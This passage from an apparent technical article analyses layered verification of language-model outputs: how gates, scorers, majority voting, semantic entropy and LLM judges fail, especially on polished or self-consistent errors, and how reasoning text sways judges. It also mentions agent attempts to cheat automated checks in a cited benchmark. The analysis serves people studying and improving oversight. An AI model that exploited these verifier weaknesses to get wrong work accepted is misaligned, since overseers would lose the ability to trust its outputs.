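| Correct | 500 | 95% | 475 | 90% | 427.5 |
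| Clumsy errors | 350 | 10% | 35 | 10% | 3.5 |
| Polished errors | 150 | 90% | 135 | 60% | 81 |
| All | 1,000 | | 645 | | 512 |

(The fractions are averages over many such batches.)

Without the gate, the scorer would accept 450 correct answers, 35 clumsy errors and 90 polished ones. It would therefore accept 125 of the 500 raw errors, a false-accept rate of 25%, and its precision would be 450 out of 575, or 78.3%.

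A developer who has tested the two layers separately might multiply their pass rates. The gate passes 95% of correct answers and 34% of wrong ones (170 of 500), while the scorer accepts 90% of correct answers and 25% of wrong ones. By this estimate, the two layers together would pass 85.5% of correct answers (427.5) and 8.5% of wrong ones (42.5), for a precision of 91.0%.

The pipeline accepts 84.5 wrong answers, about twice as many as predicted. Its true precision is therefore 83.5%, with about one accepted answer in six wrong, where the developer expected one in eleven. Polished errors make up 30% of the raw errors but 79% of those that survive the gate. The scorer still accepts 60% of polished errors and 10% of clumsy ones, but with this new mix its false-accept rate is about 50%.

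The gate improves the result from 78.3% to 83.5%, which is less than you would expect from its own figures. It removes 315 clumsy errors, but the scorer would have rejected nine in ten of them anyway. The improvement comes from stopping 40.5 wrong answers that the scorer would have accepted, though the gate also blocks 22.5 correct ones.

### Why a published error rate does not carry over

The same reasoning works for any mix of errors. For each wrong candidate, let a be its chance of passing the gate and b its chance of passing the scorer. If the two checks decide independently once the candidate is fixed, the scorer's false-accept rate among survivors is:

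E[ab] / E[a] = E[b] + Cov(a, b) / E[a]

E is the average over all wrong candidates. Cov(a, b), the covariance, is positive when candidates that pass the gate easily also tend to pass the scorer easily. E[b] is the rate a developer measures on raw errors, here 25%. In the example, the covariance is 0.084, and dividing it by 0.34 gives an increase of almost 25 percentage points.

Multiplying the layers' rates is correct only when the covariance is zero, meaning that passing the gate doesn't help predict how the scorer will rate a wrong answer. Zero covariance is unlikely when the scorer depends partly on presentation, as the process reward models in the previous section do. If the scorer were especially good at catching polished errors, the covariance could be negative, and the pipeline would do better than the developer predicted.

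*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) defines a separate false-accept rate for each wrong output, while most studies give the verifier a single rate. A verifier can be excellent at catching random errors and still accept most of the errors that a particular generator tends to make. The paper concludes that developers have to measure the rate on the generator's own errors, because results from synthetic errors or another model's errors can be misleading.

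The largest Qwen process reward model scored 78.3 at locating errors on *ProcessBench* but only 37.3 when Pandit and colleagues gave it the same task on *Hard2Verify*. The newer test has harder problems, stronger generators and stricter grading, so polish cannot explain the whole drop. Still, a developer who relied on the older score would have badly overestimated how well the model would do on the newer test.

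Artificial errors can be a poor guide to how well a verifier catches real ones, even when they are designed to deceive. In *HALLMARK* (2026), three language models caught between 92% and 100% of the adversarial false citations, but only 66% to 73% of the 90 false citations that GPT-5.1 had written. Some low error rates are therefore hard to interpret. For example, *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of verifier errors, reports that the reward model AceMath-7B-RM accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers in one test, but the researchers had made those answers by corrupting correct ones.

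The mix of errors can shift again if the verifier's verdicts affect what the generator writes next. *Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) analyzes this case mathematically, using a generator that tries a different approach after a rejection. An early false rejection then leads the generator to a wrong step that almost never appeared in the verifier's training data. A verifier trained only on fixed examples can accept wrong steps at a much higher rate than one trained on the situations its own verdicts created. In this construction, the gap grows in proportion to the complexity of the class of rules the verifier is learned from. This is a worst-case result and doesn't estimate how often the problem occurs in practice.

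### When a gate makes the output worse

In the example so far, the gate passes 95% of correct answers. Suppose it instead passes only 60%, because many correct answers are awkwardly written, like "480 names end. Is times 0.96.", and everything else stays the same. The gate now passes 300 correct answers, and the scorer accepts 270 of them, along with the same 84.5 wrong ones. Precision falls to 76.2%, below the 78.3% the scorer achieves alone.

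Testing the gate by itself would not reveal that it harms the pipeline. It passes 60% of correct answers and 34% of wrong ones, which raises the share of candidates that are correct from 50% to 64% before scoring, so by the usual measures it is a useful filter. The harm arises because most of the errors it removes are clumsy ones the scorer would have rejected, while most of the correct answers it removes are ones the scorer would have accepted.

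The exact criterion follows from the odds. With the scorer alone, the odds that an accepted answer is correct are 450 to 125. Adding the gate multiplies the first number by the share of those 450 correct answers that pass the gate, and the second by the share of those 125 wrong answers that pass it. The odds improve only if the first share is larger:

P(gate passes | correct, scorer accepts) > P(gate passes | wrong, scorer accepts)

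A gate helps only if, among the candidates the scorer would accept, it passes correct ones at a higher rate than wrong ones. The gate here passes 84.5 of the 125 wrong ones, or 67.6%, so it would help if it passed 95% of the correct ones but not if it passed 60%.

These figures assume that the scorer accepts awkward and well-written correct answers at the same rate. If it already rejects more of the awkward ones, the gate does less damage by removing them. In the best case for the gate, all 50 correct answers that the scorer rejects are among the 200 that the gate removes. The pipeline would then accept 300 correct answers and reach a precision of 78.0%, still slightly below that of the scorer alone.

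The harmful gate is a case of error laundering, in which a gate's approval makes wrong outputs more trusted, or a larger share of what is accepted, without testing whether they are true. Here, selection raises the share of wrong answers in the accepted output from 21.7% to 23.8%, although no individual error becomes more convincing. The pipeline also discards 40% of the correct answers the scorer would have accepted, so a system that resamples until something passes has to generate more candidates to get a less reliable result.

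To apply the criterion, a developer needs to know how a gate treats both correct and wrong answers. *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy* (2026) measured both for an agent that answers business questions by writing database queries. One gate checks each query before it runs for problems such as unknown tables or forbidden joins. The other checks the result for problems such as missing rows or impossible values. Together they rejected none of 140 reference queries known to be correct. But 14 of the 86 answers that passed during development were wrong, as were 8 of 24 in a separate validation set. Both gates use the same definitions of business metrics, so an error in a definition can pass both.

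### Stronger generators make errors that are harder to detect

Zhou and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence that polished errors are harder to catch. They varied the generator rather than placing a plausibility filter between it and the verifier, but this has a similar effect on the mix of errors if stronger models make fewer clumsy ones.

The study used GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, each as both generator and verifier. The problems came from 12 benchmarks, of which eight tested mathematics, one tested general academic knowledge and three tested reasoning in ordinary language. Each model wrote 64 solutions to each problem. The verifiers then judged a sample of these, balanced between correct and wrong solutions where possible. They received the problem and the solution but no reference answer, and wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict.

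Strong generators fail mostly on hard problems, which could make their errors seem harder to detect even if they were no more polished than weak generators' errors. To limit this effect, the study measured rejection rates only on problems where every generator had produced at least one wrong solution, and gave each generator equal weight on each problem.

Rejection rates still fell sharply as generators improved. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions written by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those written by Qwen3-32B. Even if the verifier accepted every correct solution, the odds multiplier from the first section would be 3.1 for the first pairing and only 1.2 for the second. Alibaba makes both Qwen models, so similarities between them may account for part of this drop. But the pattern held for nearly all the verifiers and in all three subject areas.

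To find out why, the researchers checked 98,782 wrong solutions for surface errors. They used GPT-4.1-mini to look for three faults: self-contradiction, basic mistakes in arithmetic or elementary mathematics, and failure to give a final answer. They told the model that each solution was wrong and had it look for only one fault at a time. The share of wrong solutions with surface errors fell as generators became stronger. In the cases the researchers read closely, strong generators made an early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reasoned consistently from it.

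This supports the idea that stronger generators make more polished errors. However, the analysis compares averages across generators, so it does not show that the solutions without surface errors were the ones that verifiers accepted. GPT-4.1-mini, the judge, may also have missed arithmetic slips in fluent solutions, which would explain part of the decline.

A filter helps weak generators more because it catches more of their errors. On fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-9B began 10.3 percentage points behind Gemma2-27B, but was only 2.5 points behind after GPT-4o filtered both models' solutions. With the strongest generators, there was much less to gain, and replacing a small verifier, Qwen2.5-7B, with GPT-4o made little difference.

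### Verifiers that solve the problem themselves

Polish helps explain why verifiers accept wrong answers, but verifiers also reject correct ones. Zhou and colleagues found that verifiers often work out their own answer and compare it with the candidate's. When the verifier's answer is wrong, which is more likely on hard problems, it rejects correct solutions that don't match. In a sample of GPT-4o's verdicts, 39.1% of the false rejections on hard problems contained a mistake in GPT-4o's own solution.

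This strategy can do worse than guessing. If a question has three options and the verifier always chooses a wrong one, it rejects every correct answer because none matches its own. It also accepts about half of the wrong answers, because there are only two wrong options and the generator often picks the same one. Its accuracy is therefore 0% on correct answers and about 50% on wrong ones, an average of about 25%, while a coin toss would average 50%. Zhou and colleagues use this mechanism to explain why their verifiers scored below chance on the hardest questions with few options.

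Solving the problem independently is still a better basis for a verdict than judging the prose. But it fails when the generator and the verifier are prone to the same mistake, which is more likely when the mistake is plausible. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) describes a verifier that reproduced a proof's flawed reasoning and then approved the proof.

A model that can solve a problem may still miss the flaw in someone else's solution. On the easiest mathematics problems in the study by Zhou and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly all of them, but their accuracy as verifiers differed by about 10 percentage points.

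### Evidence from newer models

Most of the models in that study date from 2024, and most were not trained to reason at length before answering. As a check, Zhou and colleagues ran two Qwen3 models as verifiers with extended reasoning turned on. Rejection rates still fell as generators became stronger, though less steeply. Extended reasoning also made errors easier to detect on easy problems.

Pandit and colleagues found a similar pattern among GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Claude wrote the weakest solutions, and all three models caught its errors most easily. Solving ability does not explain the whole ranking, though. GPT-5 got more solutions fully correct than Gemini, but Gemini's errors were the hardest to catch. In one polished error, Gemini made a general claim in an olympiad solution but proved it for only a single input. An open model, Seed-OSS-36B, accepted the step without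 mentioning the gap.

The closest counterpart from 2026 is *Justified or Just Convincing?*, by Zhu, Truong and colleagues, which tested whether a model's written justification helps a reader judge its answer. The study compared three small open models with Qwen3, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 4 Maverick and Grok-4 on five benchmarks. Three inexpensive models rated the answers with and without their justifications. On all five benchmarks, the most accurate generators tended to have the least helpful justifications, and the loss of helpfulness was concentrated on wrong answers. However, a strong model gets few of the 200 questions in each benchmark wrong, and those few may be unusually hard, a weakness that Zhou and colleagues avoided.

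The same study also followed two models, Tulu3.1-8B and OLMo2-7B, through their training, which kept each model's size and basic design fixed. After Tulu3.1-8B had trained on example responses, its justifications led raters to reject 71.7% of the wrong answers to grade-school problems that they had accepted when they saw the answer alone. After preference training, which teaches a model to favour the responses that evaluators prefer, the figure was 60.2%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that preference training makes all responses more fluent and so removes cues that would have exposed the errors.

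A further experiment gives this explanation some support. The researchers rewrote three models' justifications in a structured, professional or simplified style while keeping the answers fixed. On grade-school problems, every style made the raters less accurate for all three models. But the effects on competition problems were small and mixed, and the accuracy measure covers correct answers as well as wrong ones.

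Judges trained for the task have the same difficulty when generators improve. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained three models in three ways each, producing nine judges that choose the correct response from a pair. The training responses came from weak generators, which solved 17% to 26% of a set of olympiad-style problems. All nine judges were less accurate on responses from stronger generators, which solved 42% to 50%. Training on the stronger responses helped, and the resulting judges still judged responses from the older, weaker generators fairly well.

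Reasoning models may filter out some errors before they give an answer. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" and "wait" in 96% of solutions from Qwen3 models and 73% from DeepSeek's reasoning models, but in only 1% to 2% from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. The Qwen3 and DeepSeek models gained almost nothing from checking their own finished answers. Lu and colleagues suggest that these models had already corrected most of the errors they could detect. The phrases are only rough evidence of this, because a model can write "let me check" without doing a useful check.

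The errors that remain after a model checks its own answers should be the ones it rates as plausible. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested models on judging their own answers to questions about medical images, and the odds of a mistaken verdict were 56 times higher when the answer was wrong than when it was right. This is consistent with the prediction, but a general tendency to approve their own answers would produce the same pattern, so the result does not show that self-checking selects for plausible errors.

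Other recent studies suggest that capable verifiers depend less on appearance. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026), small models with a marking scheme gave inflated scores to wrong proofs that resembled the right one. They looked for expected features, such as a mention of the relevant theorem, and overlooked failures in the argument. Frontier models did not show this effect. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* found that small models missed flawed proofs an average of 13.3 percentage points more often than frontier models, but that small models could identify errors reliably with a varied set of prompts. One prompt reduced missed errors almost to zero for most models, though the results don't show whether the models found the real errors or simply rejected most proofs.

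The newest models can also fail in the opposite direction, by rejecting valid solutions. *VerifierBench* (2026) asked 19 models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3, to write programs that check the work of AI agents. The programs rejected between 79% and 96% of invalid solutions, depending on the model, but accepted only 21% to 70% of valid ones. On one group of tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol's programs rejected every attempt to cheat the check but accepted only 23% of the valid solutions. By the criterion above, a gate this strict can lower a pipeline's precision if the next layer would have caught most of the same errors.

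### Survivors can be easy for a different kind of check

An error that is hard for one check to catch may be easy for another. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) assembled 325 Python programs in which GPT-4 had planted a bug. Tests confirmed each bug, and the researchers kept only programs that GPT-4 wrongly approved when asked whether the code worked, so its rejection rate on this set was zero by design. Expert programmers, who had to supply an input that made the program fail whenever they rejected one, rejected 97.8% of the flawed programs.

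The medical questions in the same collection were much harder for experts. The researchers chose questions so that GPT-4 answered 80% of them wrongly, then asked practising doctors to assess its answers. The doctors could search the internet and spent a median of 29 minutes on each question, but in the human baseline they rejected only 44.4% of the wrong answers. The programmers could find out whether code worked by running it, however convincing it looked, but the doctors had no comparable test. Medical answers can also be open to dispute, and the baseline already excludes 97 of the 319 questions because neither doctor reached the official answer.

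## Is internal consistency evidence of truth?

Internal consistency is evidence of truth when the agreeing sources are at least partly independent and each is somewhat reliable. When nobody can check an answer by running a program or looking it up, developers often rely on agreement instead. They check whether the statements in an output are consistent with each other, or they ask a model the same question many times and compare the answers. These checks catch errors that vary between attempts, but they tend to miss errors that a model makes every time.

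### Two witnesses

Suppose a question has ten possible answers, one of them right. Two witnesses each give the right answer 60% of the time and otherwise choose at random among the nine wrong ones. If neither influences the other, both are right 36% of the time. Both are wrong 16% of the time, but they pick the same wrong answer in only a ninth of those cases, or 1.8% of the time overall. They therefore agree 37.8% of the time, and when they agree they are right in about 95% of cases (36 out of 37.8).

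If the second witness always copies the first, they always agree, and their shared answer is right 60% of the time. Even a little copying makes agreement less reliable. If the second witness copies one time in ten and otherwise answers independently, an agreed answer is right 87% of the time. If he copies half the time, it is right 70% of the time.

Witnesses who never communicate can still mislead if the same wrong answer attracts them both. Let p be the chance that each witness is right and h the chance that two wrong answers match:

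P(right, given agreement) = p² / (p² + (1 − p)²·h)

In the example h is 1/9, which gives 95%. If one wrong answer is so tempting that every mistaken witness gives it, h is 1 and the figure falls to 69%. The figure also depends on how reliable each witness is. If witnesses guess at random among the ten answers, p is 0.1 and the formula gives 10%, so their agreement is no evidence that the answer is right.

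### The argument in epistemology

Philosophers have long debated coherentism, the view that beliefs can support each other merely by fitting together. Erik Olsson traces the debate in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* (revised 2025). C. I. Lewis introduced the comparison with witnesses in 1946, arguing that even fairly unreliable witnesses can establish a story by telling it independently. False witnesses have so many stories to choose from that two are unlikely to choose the same one. Lewis still required each report to have some credibility of its own, but Laurence BonJour replied in 1985 that independence was enough.

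Michael Huemer proved in 1997, and Olsson proved more generally in 2002, that Lewis was right under the standard definitions. Let A be the claim and E a report of it. Reports are independent if, once we fix whether A is true, one report does not change the probability of another. Each independent report then multiplies the odds on A by P(E | A) / P(E | not A). A report with no credibility is equally likely whether A is true or false, so any number of such reports leaves the odds unchanged. If each report multiplies the odds by more than 1, two together raise them further than either alone.

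Peter Klein and Ted Warfield argued in 1994 that adding a belief can make a set of beliefs more coherent but less likely to be wholly true. In Olsson's example, Jane reports that Tweety is a bird and Carl reports that Tweety cannot fly, which fit together badly. Rick then reports that Tweety is a penguin, and all three claims fit together well. But the three claims cannot be more likely to be true together than the first two, because the third might be false. The rule about equal changes in the waiting-list answer likewise adds coherence, but it could also be false.

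Luc Bovens and Olsson found a gap in this argument in 2002. The argument compares the probabilities of the claims without counting the reports as evidence. Rick's report can make the other two more believable, so the larger set, given three reports, may be more probable than the smaller set, given two.

Later results were more damaging to coherentism. If equally reliable, independent witnesses report two sets of claims, one might expect the more coherent set to be more probable. Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proved in 2003 that no measure of coherence can guarantee this. Their method is to find two sets whose order depends on how reliable the witnesses are. Suppose that two sets of three claims have these probabilities before anyone reports them:

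| | None false | One false | Two false | All false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 10% | 20% | 0% | 70% |
| Second set | 10% | 10% | 70% | 10% |

Let x be the chance that a witness reports a claim if it is false, divided by the chance that he reports it if it is true. To find the probability that all three reported claims are true, multiply each figure in a row by x once for every false claim, then divide the first figure by the sum of the new figures. With fairly unreliable witnesses (x = 0.5), the first set is more probable, at 35% against 30%. With more reliable witnesses (x = 0.1), the second set is more probable, at 85% against 83%. A measure of coherence depends only on the claims, so it ranks the sets the same way in both cases and is wrong in one. Olsson proved a similar theorem in 2005 for two witnesses who make identical reports and whose reliability is uncertain.

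Some defenders of coherence accept these theorems but think it is still useful. In computer simulations by Staffan Angere, most cases of higher coherence were also cases of higher probability, for almost all the established measures. Other defenders dispute the premises. Huemer, who came to regard his own 1997 refutation as mistaken, argued that the standard definition of independence does not capture the ordinary idea. Some want to hold more factors fixed when comparing two sets, to which Olsson objects that, with enough of them fixed, coherence leads to truth by definition. (Olsson is a party to this dispute as well as its chronicler.)

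Another reply depends on what "no credibility" means. According to Olsson, William Roche reads BonJour as saying only that a single report leaves the claim as likely to be false as true. In *Coherentism, Truth, and Witness Agreement* (2010), Roche uses a crime with ten suspects, each with an initial 10% chance of being guilty. A report that raises one suspect's chance to 50% multiplies the odds of guilt by nine, and a second independent report of the same strength would raise the chance to 90%. On this reading the proof doesn't apply to BonJour, but only because each report is already good evidence.

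The statements in a single model-written answer are unlikely to be independent evidence, because the same model writes them all and bases each one partly on those before it, like a witness who copies another's testimony. If the statements contradict each other, though, at least one must be false. A coherence gate therefore has better grounds for rejecting an answer than for accepting one.

### Majority voting

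In majority voting, often called self-consistency, a model answers the same question several times with some randomness, and the system returns the most common answer. No sample influences another, but they all come from the same model, so whatever makes a wrong answer likely in one sample makes it likely in the rest. If one sample contains a false claim, the next is therefore more likely to contain it too, which violates the independence condition.

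Voting amplifies the answer a model gives most often. If a model gives the right answer to a question 50% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, a large enough vote will almost always be right, but if those figures are swapped, it will almost always be wrong. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, measured this effect on GPQA Diamond, 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. Voting over 64 samples made a correct answer less likely on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because a few questions gained a lot. These small models get most of the questions wrong, so losses on most questions are expected. The count also gives a tiny loss the same weight as the largest, 47 percentage points.

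Strong agreement among a model's answers does not reliably show that the majority answer is correct. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 samples that 53 participants in a graduate computer science course collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, with 50 samples per question in each run. GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80% of its samples in 77% of its GPQA runs, and 48% of those majority answers were wrong. GPT-4.1 mini gave less consistent answers but was slightly more accurate. Some of the agreement came from the order of the answer options. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, the content of the majority answer stayed the same for only 35% of the questions with GPT-4.1 mini and 56% with GPT-4.1. Some GPQA questions also appear to be ambiguous or to have a wrong answer key, which would inflate the number of high-agreement errors.

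Agreement correlated positively with correctness for every model and benchmark that Ding tested, but weakly (rank correlations of 0.20 to 0.59). It is a better guide to when to stop sampling than to whether an answer is right, since stopping once a consensus formed would have cut the number of samples by 60% without changing the error rate.

A model's runs agree on a wrong answer mostly because the model has a stable preference for it. In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) used some of each model's runs on a question to estimate its preferences among answers, then simulated independent votes that followed those preferences. For five open models, the simulation reproduced nearly all the agreement in votes that came out wrong. For GPT-4.1, it reproduced 81% to 93% on GPQA and 59% to 78% on AIME problems, and differences between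 runs could account for the rest. More samples from the same model would only confirm such a preference.

### How semantic entropy works

Majority voting needs answers that a program can match, such as numbers or option letters. Semantic entropy extends the comparison to sentences. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) introduced the method, and *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) tested it more widely.

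1. Sample several answers to the same question. Farquhar and colleagues used ten for most of their tests.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong to the same cluster if each entails the other, which another model judges.
3. Add up the model's probabilities for the answers in each cluster, rescale them so that the clusters total 1, and compute the entropy:

SE = −Σ P(c)·log P(c)

Here P(c) is the probability of cluster c, and the sum runs over the clusters. If the model's probabilities are unavailable, the share of samples in each cluster can replace them. Suppose the model answers the waiting-list question ten times, giving 500 seven times, 480 twice and 600 once. With natural logarithms, the entropy is 0.80. If all ten answers had different meanings, it would be 2.30. Without the grouping step, "the list ended at 500" and "500 names remained" would count as different answers,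 and the model would look less certain than it is. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) keeps the entropy step but groups answers by the distance between their embeddings, which are numerical representations of meaning.

If a model gives the same answer ten times, the entropy of its answers is zero, whether that answer is 500 or 480. Entropy measures how much the answers vary and doesn't depend on which number is correct. This makes it a plausibility check, although it can be a useful one.

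Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect confabulations, their term for wrong answers that are also arbitrary. For example, a model asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib gave the right protein variant in some samples and a similar wrong one in others. The standard measure of success is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen correct one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Semantic entropy averaged 0.79 over 30 combinations of model and task, compared with 0.69 for entropy computed on the exact wording. The researchers state that the method does not help when a model is systematically wrong.

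### Errors that a model repeats every time

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied those systematic cases in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They took a model's most likely answer to a question and drew 15 further samples with moderate randomness. A wrong first answer counted as a self-consistent error if all 15 samples meant the same thing, and as an inconsistent error otherwise. They counted both kinds on science and trivia questions for nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. Inconsistent errors fell sharply as models grew, while self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly. A larger model's errors are therefore more often self-consistent, and resampling cannot expose those.

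Tan and colleagues then tested how well several methods separate each kind of error from correct answers. These are the AUROC scores for Llama3.1-8B on SciQ, a set of science questions:

| Method | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Average token probability | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| The model's own estimate that its answer is true | 0.76 | 0.63 |
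| Classifier on the model's internal states | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| The same, plus a second model's internal states | 0.94 | 0.87 |

Semantic entropy does badly on self-consistent errors largely because of how those errors are defined. Their meaning varies little or not at all across samples, while some correct answers vary a little, so the errors can look more certain than the correct answers and push the score below 0.5. The other rows are more informative because those methods do not compare samples. They also did worse on self-consistent errors, which suggests that a model's confidence and internal activity are closer to those for correct answers when it makes these errors than when it makes others.

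Reasoning at length before answering can make a model's wrong answers more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, used Qwen3 models, whose reasoning can be switched on or off without changing anything else. He measured the chance that two wrong answers to the same question match, which is h in the witness formula. In all ten comparisons, across two model sizes and five benchmarks, h was higher with reasoning on. For the larger model on MATH-500, it rose from 0.30 to 0.49. If witnesses are right 60% of the time, that rise would lower the reliability of an agreed answer from 88% to 82%.

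In practice, voting lost little of its effectiveness with reasoning, because reasoning also reduces errors. The share of questions on which fewer than half the samples were correct fell by a factor of 2.7. With or without reasoning, voting over eight samples on MATH-500 captured about a quarter of the improvement still available.

A model can also be consistent in the sense that its judgments agree with what it writes. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) had ten models produce something to meet a criterion, such as an example of a concept, and then judge whether it met that criterion. The models that agreed with themselves more often also reproduced more of a set of clinician-confirmed medical mistakes, even after the researchers controlled for medical exam scores. However, a model's consistency on a concept did not predict its mistakes on that concept. With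 only ten models, some other difference between them could explain the pattern, such as a general tendency to approve, which the tests could not fully separate from consistency.

### Comparing one model with another

A second model can help with errors that the first repeats, provided that it does not share them. Tan and colleagues found that when Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors, Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same errors on only 9.6% of those questions. They used this by giving the first model's answer to a second model and training a small classifier, or probe, on the second model's internal states as it processed the answer. The final score is a weighted average of this probe's score and that of a probe on the first model:

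score = (1 − λ)·s₁ + λ·s₂

λ was chosen by testing different values on separate data. Adding the second model raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors for Llama3.1-8B from 0.79 to 0.87. When the probes were trained on trivia questions and tested on science questions, adding the second model raised the AUROC from 0.73 to 0.83.

Part of the gain probably comes from the second model's greater knowledge rather than its independence. For answers from Qwen2.5-7B, the original probe scored 0.825 alone and 0.845 when combined with a small Llama model. Combining it with Llama3.1-70B raised the score to 0.879, but the larger model's probe scored 0.874 by itself. With Qwen2.5-72B, which is from the same family as the generator, the score was 0.869, and the best weight for the original probe was zero. The 9.6% overlap is ambiguous in a similar way, since a 70-billion-parameter model may avoid many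 of a smaller model's errors because it knows the answer.

Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, compared models of similar size, which largely removes that advantage. They also needed only the models' written answers. Their score is the average difference in meaning between one model's answers and those of a group of models. If a model says 500 every time and most of the others say 480, its own answers do not vary but its score is high. The researchers compared two samples from each of five models with ten samples from one model. The mixed samples gave a better AUROC on average for all ten tasks, with the largest gain, 0.15, on questions that require combining several facts. Among a model's most consistent answers, the wrong ones differed more from the other models' answers than the correct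 ones did.

The method works best when a question has one correct answer. On summarisation, where many answers can be good, models disagree even when they are right. The method also fails when the models share an error, and Ding found signs that they often do. On GPQA questions that both GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got wrong, they chose the same wrong option 71% of the time, against 38% expected by chance. The comparison covers only 14 questions, but Claude Haiku 4.5 gave a similar result. The 9.6% from Tan and colleagues is compatible with this because they counted all the questions on which the first model was consistently wrong, including those the second model answered correctly. A second model can expose a repeated error by disagreeing, but its agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the models made independent mistakes.

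## How do explanations and earlier verdicts distort a check?

Explanations and earlier verdicts distort a check when they make it more likely to accept an answer for reasons unrelated to its correctness. In a layered pipeline, a later check often receives more than the candidate answer, such as the generator's reasoning or an earlier layer's approval. The pipeline may then average the check's score with a score for style. Any of these can lead the pipeline to accept a wrong answer it would otherwise have rejected.

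### Reading the generator's reasoning

A checker that sees only "500" as the answer to the waiting-list question has to work out the right number or guess. If it also sees the explanation that equal percentage changes cancel, it may notice that this is false or be persuaded by it.

*How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) measured both effects. Qwen3-8B answered 500 short factual questions and got 23.2% of them right. Ten models then judged each answer twice, once from the answer alone and once with Qwen's reasoning included. The table shows accept rates and precision calculated from the results for six of these judges, with the answer-only figure first.

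| Judge | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers accepted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% → 86% | 84% → 96% | 34% → 25% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 58% → 74% | 94% → 94% | 33% → 28% |
| GLM-4-Z1-32B | 19% → 57% | 75% → 85% | 54% → 31% |
| GPT-4o | 30% → 29% | 89% → 83% | 47% → 47% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% → 23% | 91% → 75% | 38% → 49% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% → 8% | 91% → 56% | 49% → 69% |

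All seven weaker judges accepted more wrong answers after reading the reasoning. Qwen3-8B's precision fell to 25%, barely above the 23% that a pipeline would get with no check. The three strongest judges accepted fewer wrong answers, although Claude also rejected almost half of the correct ones. But when DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the answers and the reasoning, every judge became more lenient. All the judges had to give a verdict immediately, so the results may not carry over to judges that reason first.

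Reading the reasoning behind an answer can raise a judge's overall accuracy while making it accept more wrong answers. On a set of grade-school mathematics answers, 94% were correct, so a judge that accepted every answer would have scored 94%. Qwen3-8B's accuracy as a judge rose from 75.2% when it saw only the answer to 94.6% when it also read the reasoning. It did so by accepting 99% of all answers, including 26 of the 30 wrong ones, up from 12 when it saw only the answer.

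Tu and colleagues tested what influenced the verdicts by adding four true but irrelevant statements, such as how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun, to the start of the reasoning. The answers stayed the same, but Qwen3-8B's acceptance rate fell from 91% to 61%, GPT-4o's from 49% to 18% and DeepSeek-V3.1's from 24% to 1%. The same statements usually had a smaller effect at the end. Since 45% of these answers were correct, DeepSeek-V3.1 must have rejected nearly all the correct ones because of how the reasoning read. However, a judge could reasonably take irrelevant facts as a sign that the generator had malfunctioned.

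### When a right answer hides wrong steps

A correct answer can lead a checker to accept flawed reasoning, just as fluent reasoning can lead it to accept a wrong answer. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) took correct solutions to mathematics problems and damaged the reasoning but kept the answer. They removed a premise from the problem, shuffled the steps, deleted an essential step or replaced the argument with a circular one. Nine reasoning models then graded the solutions from 0 to 3, and any grade below 3 counted as noticing the flaw.

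The models solved at least 94.7% of the original problems and correctly graded at least 97.4% of solutions when both the answer and the reasoning were wrong. But when only the reasoning was wrong, OpenAI's o1 noticed the flaw in 25.2% of solutions, GPT-5 in 51.6%, and Claude Fable 5, which did best, in 83.4%. Process reward models had similar trouble.

The researchers also tested 195 people on a set of easier problems. The participants solved 80.8% of the problems and noticed 74.5% of the flaws in solutions with right answers, a much smaller gap than most of the models had. People did little better than chance at detecting deleted steps, and the models also did poorly. Some of those failures may reflect different standards about how much a solution can leave out. Graders could also disagree about circular solutions. GPT-6 Astra gave full marks to one that derives the number of trucks in a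 toy collection from an invented "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium". That solution does include the fact that 20 trucks and twice as many cars make 60 vehicles, so a generous teacher might have given it some credit.

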